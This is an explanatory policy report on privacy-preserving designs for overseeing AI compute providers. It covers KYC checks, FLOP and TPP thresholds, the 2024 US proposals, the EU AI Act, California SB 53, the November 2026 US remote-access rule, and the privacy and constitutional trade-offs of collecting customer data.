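# Data-minimizing and privacy-preserving designs for compute-provider oversight

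## What does compute-provider oversight need to know, and what is private?

Compute-provider oversight is a way for governments to follow, and sometimes restrict, the development of large AI systems through compute providers, the cloud companies and data-center operators that rent out AI chips. "Compute" is the computing power used to train or run AI models. In most proposals, the provider verifies its customers' identities (a duty known in banking as know-your-customer, or KYC), records how much compute they use, and reports the largest users to a public authority. These records can identify people, reveal business plans and give a government a new means of surveillance. A number of designs are therefore meant to give the authority the information its task requires and as little else as possible. Some limit which customers a provider reports or how long it keeps their records, others replace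 names with codes, and the most technical replace the records with signed statements from the chips or with cryptographic proofs.

### Why rented compute became a point of oversight

A developer trains an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Training the most capable models, often called frontier models, takes clusters of tens of thousands of specialized chips, which many developers rent because they cost so much to build. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power, or compute, is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models, which people can easily copy and share. A large cluster is hard to hide, its owner can refuse access to it, its operator can measure how much work it does, and few companies make the chips.

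Export controls provided a more immediate reason for oversight. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet from US providers, which had no obligation to verify its identity. They advised against a blanket ban on such rentals. Unlike a chip seller, who cannot recall an exported chip, a provider can cut off a customer at any moment and already knows how much compute that customer uses. KYC checks on the largest customers would make use of that control and information.

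On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule extending export controls from chip shipments to remote access (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule's primary aim is to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of AI compute from data centers in third countries, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

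Export control explains the interest in foreign customers. The interest in everyone else comes from a safety argument, adopted in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), that new and possibly dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, reflected both concerns. It told developers to report their own training runs above 10^26 operations and directed the Commerce Department to make US providers report foreign customers' runs of that size.

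An authority with these worries wants to know whether a very large run is taking place, how large it is, who is behind it, and whether the law permits it. Some of these questions intrude on the customer's privacy much more than others. A meter reading is enough to show the run's size. To determine whether the run is legal, the authority may only need to check a name against a sanctions list. But if legality depends on what data went into the model and which safety tests the developer ran, the authority needs detailed information about the customer's work.

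Some of the biggest developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centers, so provider and customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover this internal use too. They suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for these cases, because the provider then has the same interest in false reports as the developer.

### What a provider holds, what it can infer and what it cannot see

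Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. The information they catalogued falls into three groups.

| Group | Contents | What it helps to answer | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Names, addresses, payment and tax details, IP addresses; type and number of chips, hours of use | Who the customer is; the most compute it can have used | Identity details: yes. Chips and hours: very hard or impossible |
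| Usage patterns | Power draw, traffic between servers, how busy the chips and their memory are | Whether the work is training; how much compute it really took | Often, at a cost in efficiency |
| Customer content | Code, training data, settings, model weights | Whether the run meets rules about data or safety tests | Unclear |

Billing records are a more reliable guide to how much compute a customer used than to who the customer is. A provider has to know which chips it assigned to whom and for how long in order to send an invoice, but a name or an IP address is much easier to fake. For customers at frontier scale, Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" of banks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners. Identifying who is behind a run is the most intrusive use of billing records and also the least reliable, which pushes a regulator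 towards collecting more information.

Usage patterns can help indicate what a customer is doing. A large training run of the kind common in 2024 keeps tens of thousands of chips evenly busy, sends data between servers in regular patterns and exchanges little data with the outside internet. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, typically produces a more variable load. Providers often already collect this usage data to maintain their clusters and tune their services.

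It is less certain how well providers could sort workloads this way. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 workloads, that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. But in such studies the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on few types of hardware, and even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers can also disguise their workloads, for instance with unusual number formats or deliberately inefficient code. Customers who rent "bare metal" run all the software on the machine themselves, which makes readings from inside the chip hard to get. The patterns also change as training methods change. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, involves a lot of inference,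 so from outside it presumably looks different from the training of 2024.

Providers promise by contract not to look at customer content without permission, except to keep the service running or when the law compels them. Encryption also protects this content, above all through "confidential computing", in which the processor keeps the work in a protected area that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. A court order can override the contractual promise, but it cannot make a provider hand over a key it never had. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot currently check what data a developer used, or whether it ran a given safety test, without direct access to code and data, and they consider such routine access unacceptable.

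### From chip-hours to FLOP and TPP

The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A run's size is its total count of FLOP, while a chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. The Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Real runs stay well below the peak because chips wait for data and for one another. At 35% utilization, one H100 working for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) delivers

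10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP,

and a run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 33,000 of them for 100 days. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure, around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. At the same peak speed that cluster would deliver about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and some 38,000 chips would be enough.

Providers bill in chip-hours, so the same calculation can be done from an invoice. The run above takes about 79 million H100-hours, or 28 million with perfect utilization. A customer billed for less than 28 million H100-hours cannot have completed such a run with that provider, at least not with the usual 16-bit numbers. Above that, the answer depends on how fully the chips were used, which the invoice does not show. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish a theoretical compute budget (chips × hours × assumed speed) from an empirical one that uses hardware readings.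 Both give an upper limit for any single job, because a customer can divide the same chips among one large run, a dozen small ones and a chatbot service.

Oversight needs to know the rate of computation as well as the total. A developer could train a model for 25 days with each of four providers in turn. None of them would see 10^26 FLOP, but each would see a cluster of 33,000 chips, so Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both the rate and the total.

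US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which describes a chip's capability and not how long it is used. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives about the same TPP. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum over a group of chips. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750). This threshold marks a very different amount of compute from the 10^26 FLOP figure, since 760 H100s at 35% utilization would take around 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

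### Three kinds of privacy

Oversight aimed at a handful of companies can still collect sensitive data about the people behind them. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the data of individuals and mostly does not cover company data. Chip-hours and power readings therefore raise little concern about personal privacy, but identity checks raise more because they cover companies' owners and directors. The KYC file that Egan and Heim sketch contains the full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity document number of key personnel and every beneficial owner (roughly, anyone with substantial control or at least a quarter of the shares).

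Trade secrets are a larger concern. Heim and colleagues call the information their proposal relies on "non-confidential", which is true for the provider, who already has it, but not for the customer's competitors. Anyone who learns that a laboratory has rented 33,000 chips from March to June can guess the size of its next model and roughly when it will appear. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are both providers and competitors, since they rent out compute and also have AI products of their own or stakes in AI developers. Both papers nevertheless propose that providers exchange information so that they can spot a customer who splits a run among them. Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges.

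Customers also fear the government that receives the reports. Providers are already subject to surveillance law. Heim and colleagues report that Microsoft received US orders in 2022 under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covering at least 42,000 customer accounts. They also report that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese companies to assist state intelligence work on request. The European Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, because they did not sufficiently protect Europeans' privacy. Although none of this concerned AI training, it explains why a foreign customer might leave a US provider that starts to report on it.

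A measure that protects one of these interests may not protect another. For example, encryption keeps a laboratory's weights from its provider, but the directors' home addresses remain on file.

### Data minimization and structured transparency

Data minimization is the principle that an organization should collect, share and keep no more information than a stated purpose requires. The GDPR requires this for personal data. In compute oversight, the limits on collecting, sharing and keeping can differ. A provider that has to find runs above 10^26 FLOP must count chip-hours for all its customers, which it does anyway, but it need share only the few runs above that threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep most records to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would reduce what the government sees but not what the provider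 holds. How much the principle limits also depends on how narrowly the purpose is defined. "Detect runs above 10^26 FLOP" would not justify collecting birth dates, whereas "monitor emerging AI risks" would justify collecting almost anything.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a more detailed framework. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, for who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. In a secret ballot, for example, voters learn the count without learning how their neighbors voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog reveals whether a bag is safe but nothing else about its contents. The paper divides the problem into five parts and illustrates them with a mailed letter. The compute examples here are not from the paper.

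| Part | Meaning | In a letter | In a compute report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the information cannot read it | The envelope | The provider totals a run's FLOP without seeing code or data |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to further facts | Leaving sensitive matters out | The regulator learns that a run crossed the line and cannot deduce the model's design |
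| Input verification | The information comes from the claimed source | The signature | The chip counts come from real meters, and the name belongs to a real firm |
| Output verification | The processing was correct | A wax seal against tampering | The provider applied the right formula to all of the customer's chips |
| Flow governance | Those with a stake can trust that the agreed use will hold | A safe with a lock that only the recipient can open | No single agency can widen the reports or put them to a new use |

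Verification conflicts with privacy here, and Trask and colleagues trace the conflict to three problems. The copy problem is that once someone has a copy of the information, only legal or social sanctions restrain its use. The bundling problem is that it is often impossible to prove one fact without revealing others. A doorman who needs only someone's age also sees the name and address on their driver's license, and he would have no reason to trust a birth date cut out of the card. Similarly, the page of a compute provider's invoice that proves the chip-hours may also show the price, the dates and the customer's name. The recursive oversight problem is that if a trusted third party looks at everything and passes on one fact, somebody has to oversee the third party. Trask and colleagues think that cryptographic tools can largely overcome the bundling and recursive oversight problems, but that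 nothing will ever fully solve the copy problem. In 2020 they also noted that general-purpose software for many of these tools did not yet exist.

The framework covers how information is handled, but not whether it is used for good ends. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a company that processes its users' data under perfect encryption and uses the results to manipulate them. A register of AI developers could satisfy all five parts of the framework and still help a government decide which laboratories to pressure.

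## What do the rules written so far collect?

Since January 2024, the United States, the European Union and California have written rules that use an amount of compute to decide who must give the government information. Only one of the five texts compared here, a US proposal that never took effect, would have made compute providers report their customers' training runs. The European and Californian rules require AI developers to report on themselves. The US rule of November 2026 applies to companies that sell chips to foreign data centers, and to the data centers. None of these governments therefore gets routine reports from cloud companies about large training runs, although the November rule makes private companies gather a good deal of information about each other's customers.

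| Text | Who reports | Trigger | Contents | Names a cloud customer? | How long records last | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers | A foreign customer's training of a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks | Identity, payment and contact details, IP addresses; estimated operations, dates, chip type, security practices | Yes | At least two years after the account's last use or closing | Not in force |
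| US proposal, September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners | A run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, planned within six months | Quarterly notice, then answers on training, security, weights and safety tests | No | No deletion date | Not in force |
| EU AI Act | Model developers | 10^25 FLOP of training | Evidence that the model meets the threshold; technical documentation on request | No | Officials delete data they no longer need; representatives of non-EU developers keep documentation for ten years | In force since August 2025 |
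| California SB 53 | Model developers | 10^26 operations of training, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, risk summaries, incidents | No | Developers keep unredacted originals for five years | In force since January 2026 |
| US rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters and foreign data centers | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for companies from restricted countries; certain chip shipments to five countries | Parties to the shipment, their parents, chip type and quantity; for one exception, the customer and its compute | Only under that exception and in license applications | Five years, the general period for export records | In force since 19 November 2026, comments open until January 2027 |

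### The two US proposals of 2024

The January 2024 proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. It combined two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, added reporting of training runs.

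The hacking order led to a proposal for identity checks on every foreign account, including small accounts and free trials. Cloud providers would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, along with the IP addresses used to reach the account and the time of each access. They would have collected the same information for the account's beneficial owners. Providers would have kept these records themselves and certified their identity programs to Commerce once a year. A provider with an approved program against abuse of its servers could have asked for an exemption. Americans would also have had to answer questions, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

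The AI order led to a proposal that would have required a provider to notify BIS within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The report would have contained the customer's identity details and security practices, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. Until a more technical definition was set, the reporting threshold would have been the order's 10^26 operations. The proposal set no threshold for collecting information, only for sharing it with the government.

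The September 2024 proposal, also from BIS, would have required US companies to report their own plans, instead of having cloud providers report on customers. Companies would have notified BIS each quarter if, within the next six months, they planned a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to acquire a cluster with fast networking between its machines that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. A cluster of that size could finish a 10^26 run in about 12 days at peak, or 33 days at the 35% utilization assumed earlier.

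After receiving a company's notice, BIS would have sent it questions, with 30 days to reply, about its training activities, its physical and digital security, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of its "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. BIS expected no more than about 15 companies to cross the thresholds. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry for defense purposes and restricts the release outside government of confidential business information gathered that way. The proposal set no date for deleting the answers.

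Commerce had not finalized either proposal when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and it appears not to have finalized either since. The revoked order was the basis for the September proposal and for the January proposal's reports on training runs. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, so Commerce could return to the identity checks without a new order. The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not revive either proposal. It amends only the export regulations, while the 2024 proposals would have added to other parts of Commerce's regulations.

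### Developers who report on themselves

The EU AI Act puts its duty on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, not a cloud company. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. By the previous section's arithmetic, about 3,300 H100s could reach that figure in 100 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the notice can be due well before training ends.

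The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The Commission's AI Office can also request technical documentation, which covers the FLOP used, the training time and the model's energy consumption. The Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models, with an exception for trade secrets. The law also requires data minimization. Officials may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it, though the law leaves them to judge when that is.

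California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, normally every three months. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also notify the state of serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

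SB 53 uses compute to determine which developers it covers, but does not require them to report how much they used. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, provided they explain the kind of redaction and keep the original for five years. The redacted material stays with the developer and remains available if an investigator later has grounds to demand it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 has no such requirement.

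Self-reporting requires no identity checks, because the developer already has the information it must report. But the authority has nothing to compare the report with. If a developer doesn't report, or undercounts its FLOP, the only records that would contradict it are its cloud provider's invoices, and neither law requires the provider to send them to the authority.

### What sets off the November 2026 rule

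For years BIS held that selling computing capacity was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The position became important after the United States restricted chip sales to China. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, in part because data centers there rented computing time to Chinese companies.

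The central provision of the November 2026 rule, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license to ship or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, for anyone with "knowledge" that they are for use in a data center outside the United States that gives access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for a restricted company. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

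With newer hardware than the H100, a restricted customer crosses the threshold with fewer chips. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips are enough, or five of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect in practice and which the new rule formally rescinds, would have let a single customer receive more than twice as much each year without a license. Since the measure ignores time, the data center does not have to know how long the customer uses the chips, or whether it trains a model on them at all. (The next section takes up whether such thresholds are well placed.)

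The rule counts capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A digital link is enough. An operator with 400 H100s for one customer in Norway and 400 for the same customer in Finland would presumably have to add them up if its software runs the two sites as a single pool, which brings the customer to a total processing performance of about 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not settle whether an operator must also combine the access of separate restricted customers, such as two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each. If it must, it needs a running total for every restricted company it serves, however small.

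The license requirement can also arise long after delivery. If a data center buys its chips lawfully and later starts renting more than the threshold to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorization, even though the chips have not moved. Operators that already served restricted companies with a "significant volume of compute" must have a license by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule doesn't define that phrase, but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the same 12,000,000 (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

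### Owners, and customers' customers

A chip seller needs information about the data center's own customer checks to show that it had no knowledge of a forbidden use. Those checks must cover whether someone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this goes further than the license test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, because control can exist without majority ownership.

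The inquiry also extends to the customer's own clients. BIS counts compute as going "for" a restricted company even when the data center's customer is unrestricted, if that customer trains models for the restricted company, helps to train them or provides it with models. A software company in Singapore might, for example, rent 1,000 H100s in Norway and fine-tune models for clients. Its name, owners and invoices would look ordinary to the Norwegian data center, which would need its client list to tell whether any client is restricted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that, to get this information, data centers will need to change their rental contracts and their customers will need to change their own terms of service.

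If a data center cannot or will not give enough information, the seller has a "red flag" and is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption lets the system work without a direct order to every cloud company in the world. A foreign operator has no general duty to answer an American chip company, but it will struggle to buy chips if it doesn't. The presumption is the same whether the operator is hiding something or has a good reason to refuse, such as a promise of confidentiality to its customers or a national privacy law that forbids it to pass on directors' details.

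How much customer information a data center must give the seller is open to interpretation. The rule's note on diligence concerns *whether* any customer has restricted owners, so a data center could conceivably answer with a description of its procedures and a signed "none". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) similarly describes the duty as asking whether the data center's customers are restricted entities. Such an answer would protect privacy fairly well, since the seller would learn a conclusion but no names. But the seller must have "sufficient" information and be able to produce it for BIS, and it is liable if it gets this wrong, so a cautious seller will probably ask for more than the minimum. Chip and server companies could then end up with lists of their customers' customers, including firms that buy from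 their competitors.

The threshold does little to limit this collection. It determines when a license is necessary, but a data center has to look into a customer's ownership before it can tell that the customer is unrestricted. The January 2024 proposal would likewise have required checking everyone to find a few.

BIS has used this kind of condition before, in a January 2026 Federal Register rule on licenses for chip exports to China that requires the recipient to screen remote users rigorously. The November rule extends the idea from individual licenses to chip sales in general.

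### What reaches the government

Most of this information stays with companies, and BIS sees it only on request. A seller that ships chips without a license must notify the recipient that the restricted use would need authorization and keep a record of the notice, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The general export regulations require companies to keep such records for at least five years and set no maximum.

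The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. According to the National Law Review, the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users, the product name and model number, its export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports show where chips went but don't identify who rents them, unless BIS interprets "additional end users" to include cloud customers. They cover only American-owned recipients, so BIS gets its most regular data on the companies it apparently trusts most.

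One filing does name a cloud customer. Restricted companies may use compute without a license for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, for example on shopping sites and social networks. Whoever relies on this exception must send BIS the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP it gets and the checks performed. The exception applies only if the system does nothing else and generates no new text, images, video or software. An operator that cannot see its customers' content cannot easily confirm this. Katten advises data centers to get written statements of use from customers, along with rights to audit those customers and end the contract. Although the rule's reporting fields look modest, such an audit right could expose the code that confidential computing is meant to protect. Katten also notes that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exception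 by requiring a license for recommender systems after 90 days.

The November rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It does not require anyone to identify a Chinese company renting from an American facility, as the January 2024 proposal would have. It also does not require anyone to report a training run's FLOP count, start date or safety tests.

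The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before any public comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 19 January 2027 and suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity. WilmerHale sees some doubt about whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule, because BIS had supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, and Congress has not passed it.

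### The privacy objections and the constitutional line

In their first commentaries on the November rule, law firms complained mostly about cost, vague terms and legal authority. Privacy featured more in the debate over the 2024 plans, whose critics included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organization in Washington. The privacy problem is clearest in the January proposal, which would have had cloud companies build a file on each foreign customer, with a log of when and from where the customer connected. The purpose was to find a small number of hackers and perhaps a handful of large training runs. Providers would have had to collect the same information on a foreign journalist renting a ten-dollar server to host a website as on a laboratory renting 30,000 chips.

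The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer storage or computing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process. With a subpoena, an agency can get a customer's name, address, network address, connection times and means of payment, which is close to the list in the January proposal. The agency generally needs a warrant to get the contents of stored files. The proposal would have replaced the subpoena, which concerns a particular customer, with an ongoing duty to report everyone who met a description.

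Lu argued in 2025 that US constitutional law, too, treats usage figures and encrypted content differently. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people have no protected expectation of privacy in records they give to a bank or in the phone numbers they dial, because they have knowingly given the information to a company. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court had upheld a law requiring banks to keep records and report large transactions. Chip-hours look much like these records, because the provider records them for its own billing and the customer knows that it does.

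A duty to report how much compute a customer used has a much stronger legal basis than a duty to report what the customer did with it. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court required a warrant for emails stored with an internet provider, even though the provider could read them. A customer who encrypts training data and weights has an even stronger claim to privacy, because they have taken steps to keep the provider out.

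In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, even though the phone company held them, because they revealed so much about a person's life. Detailed power and network readings over several months could also reveal more than a bill does. But a company's training run is far less personal than someone's movements, and the Court has long given companies less protection than individuals against government inquiries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. That ruling protected the business holding the records, so a cloud provider could perhaps rely on it if officials demanded to look through its customer files at will.

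Foreign customers would gain little from these protections. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a foreign citizen's property in Mexico. The January 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule therefore mainly target the customers with the weakest constitutional claim. The protections matter chiefly to providers and to Americans who are checked in the process.

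### The case for collecting more

The arguments for fuller collection start with laws that restrict certain companies, which a regulator cannot apply if it knows only the size of a run. Names alone are not enough either, since a restricted company can create a subsidiary with a new name in a few days. BIS gives this as its reason for asking about ownership and control, which it says will prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. The Singaporean software company in the earlier example shows why BIS also asks about customers' customers, since the data center's records could all be accurate and complete while the compute still went to a restricted company.

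Old records also have a use that no one can specify in advance. BIS now maintains that since 2023 its rules have required a license for chips going to a foreign data center when a restricted company remotely uses more than half of the center's compute. It urges companies in breach to come forward. Only a data center's customer records from 2024 can show whether it crossed the 50 percent line that year, and few operators would have thought then that they needed to keep them. Critics will say that the same argument would justify keeping every record forever, and that customers have a reason to want old records deleted if a government applies new interpretations of its rules to past conduct.

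The gap is larger for safety. BIS wanted to know whether models that the defense industry might come to rely on were dependable and secure, so its September 2024 proposal covered red-team results and the protection of model weights, neither of which can be inferred from a FLOP count. Customer data from a compute provider would not have supplied this information either, so the argument for collecting more supports asking the developer. SB 53 does this through risk summaries, which do not require the cloud provider to inspect customer activity.

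The strongest argument against the wider ownership checks is that they are meant to find few customers. There is a good case for checking customers who rent hundreds of advanced chips, the level at which the November rule's license requirement begins. The case is much weaker for the other customers, whom a data center must also check to establish that the requirement does not apply.

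## Is it enough to report only runs that cross a compute threshold?

A simpler way to keep most customers out of government files is threshold-crossing reporting, in which the provider tells the authority about a customer only when that customer's compute use passes a set amount. This limits what the government receives much more than it limits what the provider has to know.

### From the meter to the report

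The provider first checks the size of each customer's order. Heim and colleagues expect only a few customers of any one provider to rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so this step rules out almost everyone. For the rest, the provider converts chip-hours into FLOP, using an assumed utilization rate, and adds the result to a running total. Egan and Heim want providers to keep monitoring the total after signing the contract, because customers may buy more compute later, and to begin identity checks as a customer approaches the threshold. When the total crosses the threshold, the provider sends a report, which need contain only the customer's name, the date of the crossing and the estimated total.

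If a provider rents AI chips to 2,000 companies and three of them cross the threshold in a year, the government learns three names. It can infer that the other 1,997 stayed below the threshold, but it learns nothing about their size, plans or owners. To find those three, however, the provider has to add up usage for far more companies and know which accounts belong to the same one. Invoices already list chip-hours, but a yearly total across a company's accounts is a new record, and it shows how fast the company is growing.

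The check on order size can reduce the number of running totals a provider keeps. An H100 running at peak speed for a year does about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a customer that never has more than 320 of them cannot reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. For that customer, the provider only needs to check that the number of chips has stayed at or below 320.

The total depends heavily on the utilization figure. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report on its own models, uses the EU's hardware formula, which is the same calculation. It assumes 30% utilization for one small model. For the largest model, its estimate of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP is about 65% of what the chips could have done at peak. A provider that assumed 35% would have estimated 2.5 × 10^23, little more than half the developer's figure. Assuming peak speed avoids such underestimates, but it overstates a run at 35% utilization almost threefold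 and leads to reports on customers whose runs were well below the threshold.

### Runs, customers or clusters

A threshold can apply to a single training run, a customer's total use over a period, or the capacity of the cluster a customer can use.

| Unit | What the provider must know | What a report tells the authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Which chip-hours went into the same model | How much compute one model took | The provider usually cannot see where one run ends and the next begins |
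| Customer over a period | All the customer's chip-hours in that period | The most that any single run can have used | The total includes chatbots, experiments and abandoned runs |
| Cluster capacity | How many chips the customer has now and how they are connected | The customer could carry out a large run | The report does not show what the chips do, or for how long |

Counting by run best matches the safety concern, which is about particular models. The EU and California both count this way and put the duty on developers, who know which work belongs to which model. *Thomson* adds up the compute from every stage of training, including later adjustments to the model's behavior. A provider could add up these stages only if the customer declared them or a classifier of the kind described earlier identified them, and the classifier would sometimes be wrong.

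A provider can add up each customer's compute without knowing what it is used for, but most AI compute does not go into training the models that companies release. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that such training takes 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and to running finished models. About 900 H100s rented for a year at 35% utilization reach 10^25 FLOP whether they train a model or serve a chatbot. A threshold on customer totals would therefore cover companies that have never trained a large model.

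Capacity thresholds require the least history, because the provider compares the chips a customer has today with the threshold and can then discard yesterday's count. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second in Executive Order 14110 applied only to clusters with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. That condition excludes large groups of chips that are too poorly connected to train one model together.

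There is little agreement on where to set a capacity threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates proposals for international AI agreements, in which licensing or monitoring would begin at capacities ranging from 16 H100s to 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s). The November 2026 US rule falls near the top of that range, and the threshold in the revoked executive order was about 100 times higher.

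### Look-back windows and affiliates

A running total needs a starting date. Without one, a customer that rents 100 H100s for ordinary work would pass 10^25 FLOP after about nine years. The provider can avoid this by adding up use only over a recent period, called a look-back window, but the window has to be about as long as the runs the authority wants to find. The run of 33,000 H100s in the earlier example takes 100 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. With a 30-day window, the provider would never see more than 3 × 10^25. A 12-month window would show the whole run, but the provider would then have to keep a year of usage records for every customer large enough to come near the threshold.

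Calendar-based windows are easier to administer but less reliable. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small amounts of compute allowed each recipient 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Under that wording, a buyer could have taken one full allowance in December and another in January. Similarly, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP that began in mid-November would appear as 5 × 10^25 in each of two years. A rolling window, which covers the most recent 12 months, avoids this problem.

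The provider also has to decide whether affiliated companies count as one customer. Three subsidiaries that each rent 12,000 H100s for 100 days do about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP each, below a threshold of 10^26, but together they exceed it. To add up their compute, the provider must know that they have the same parent, so it still needs ownership checks even with a compute threshold.

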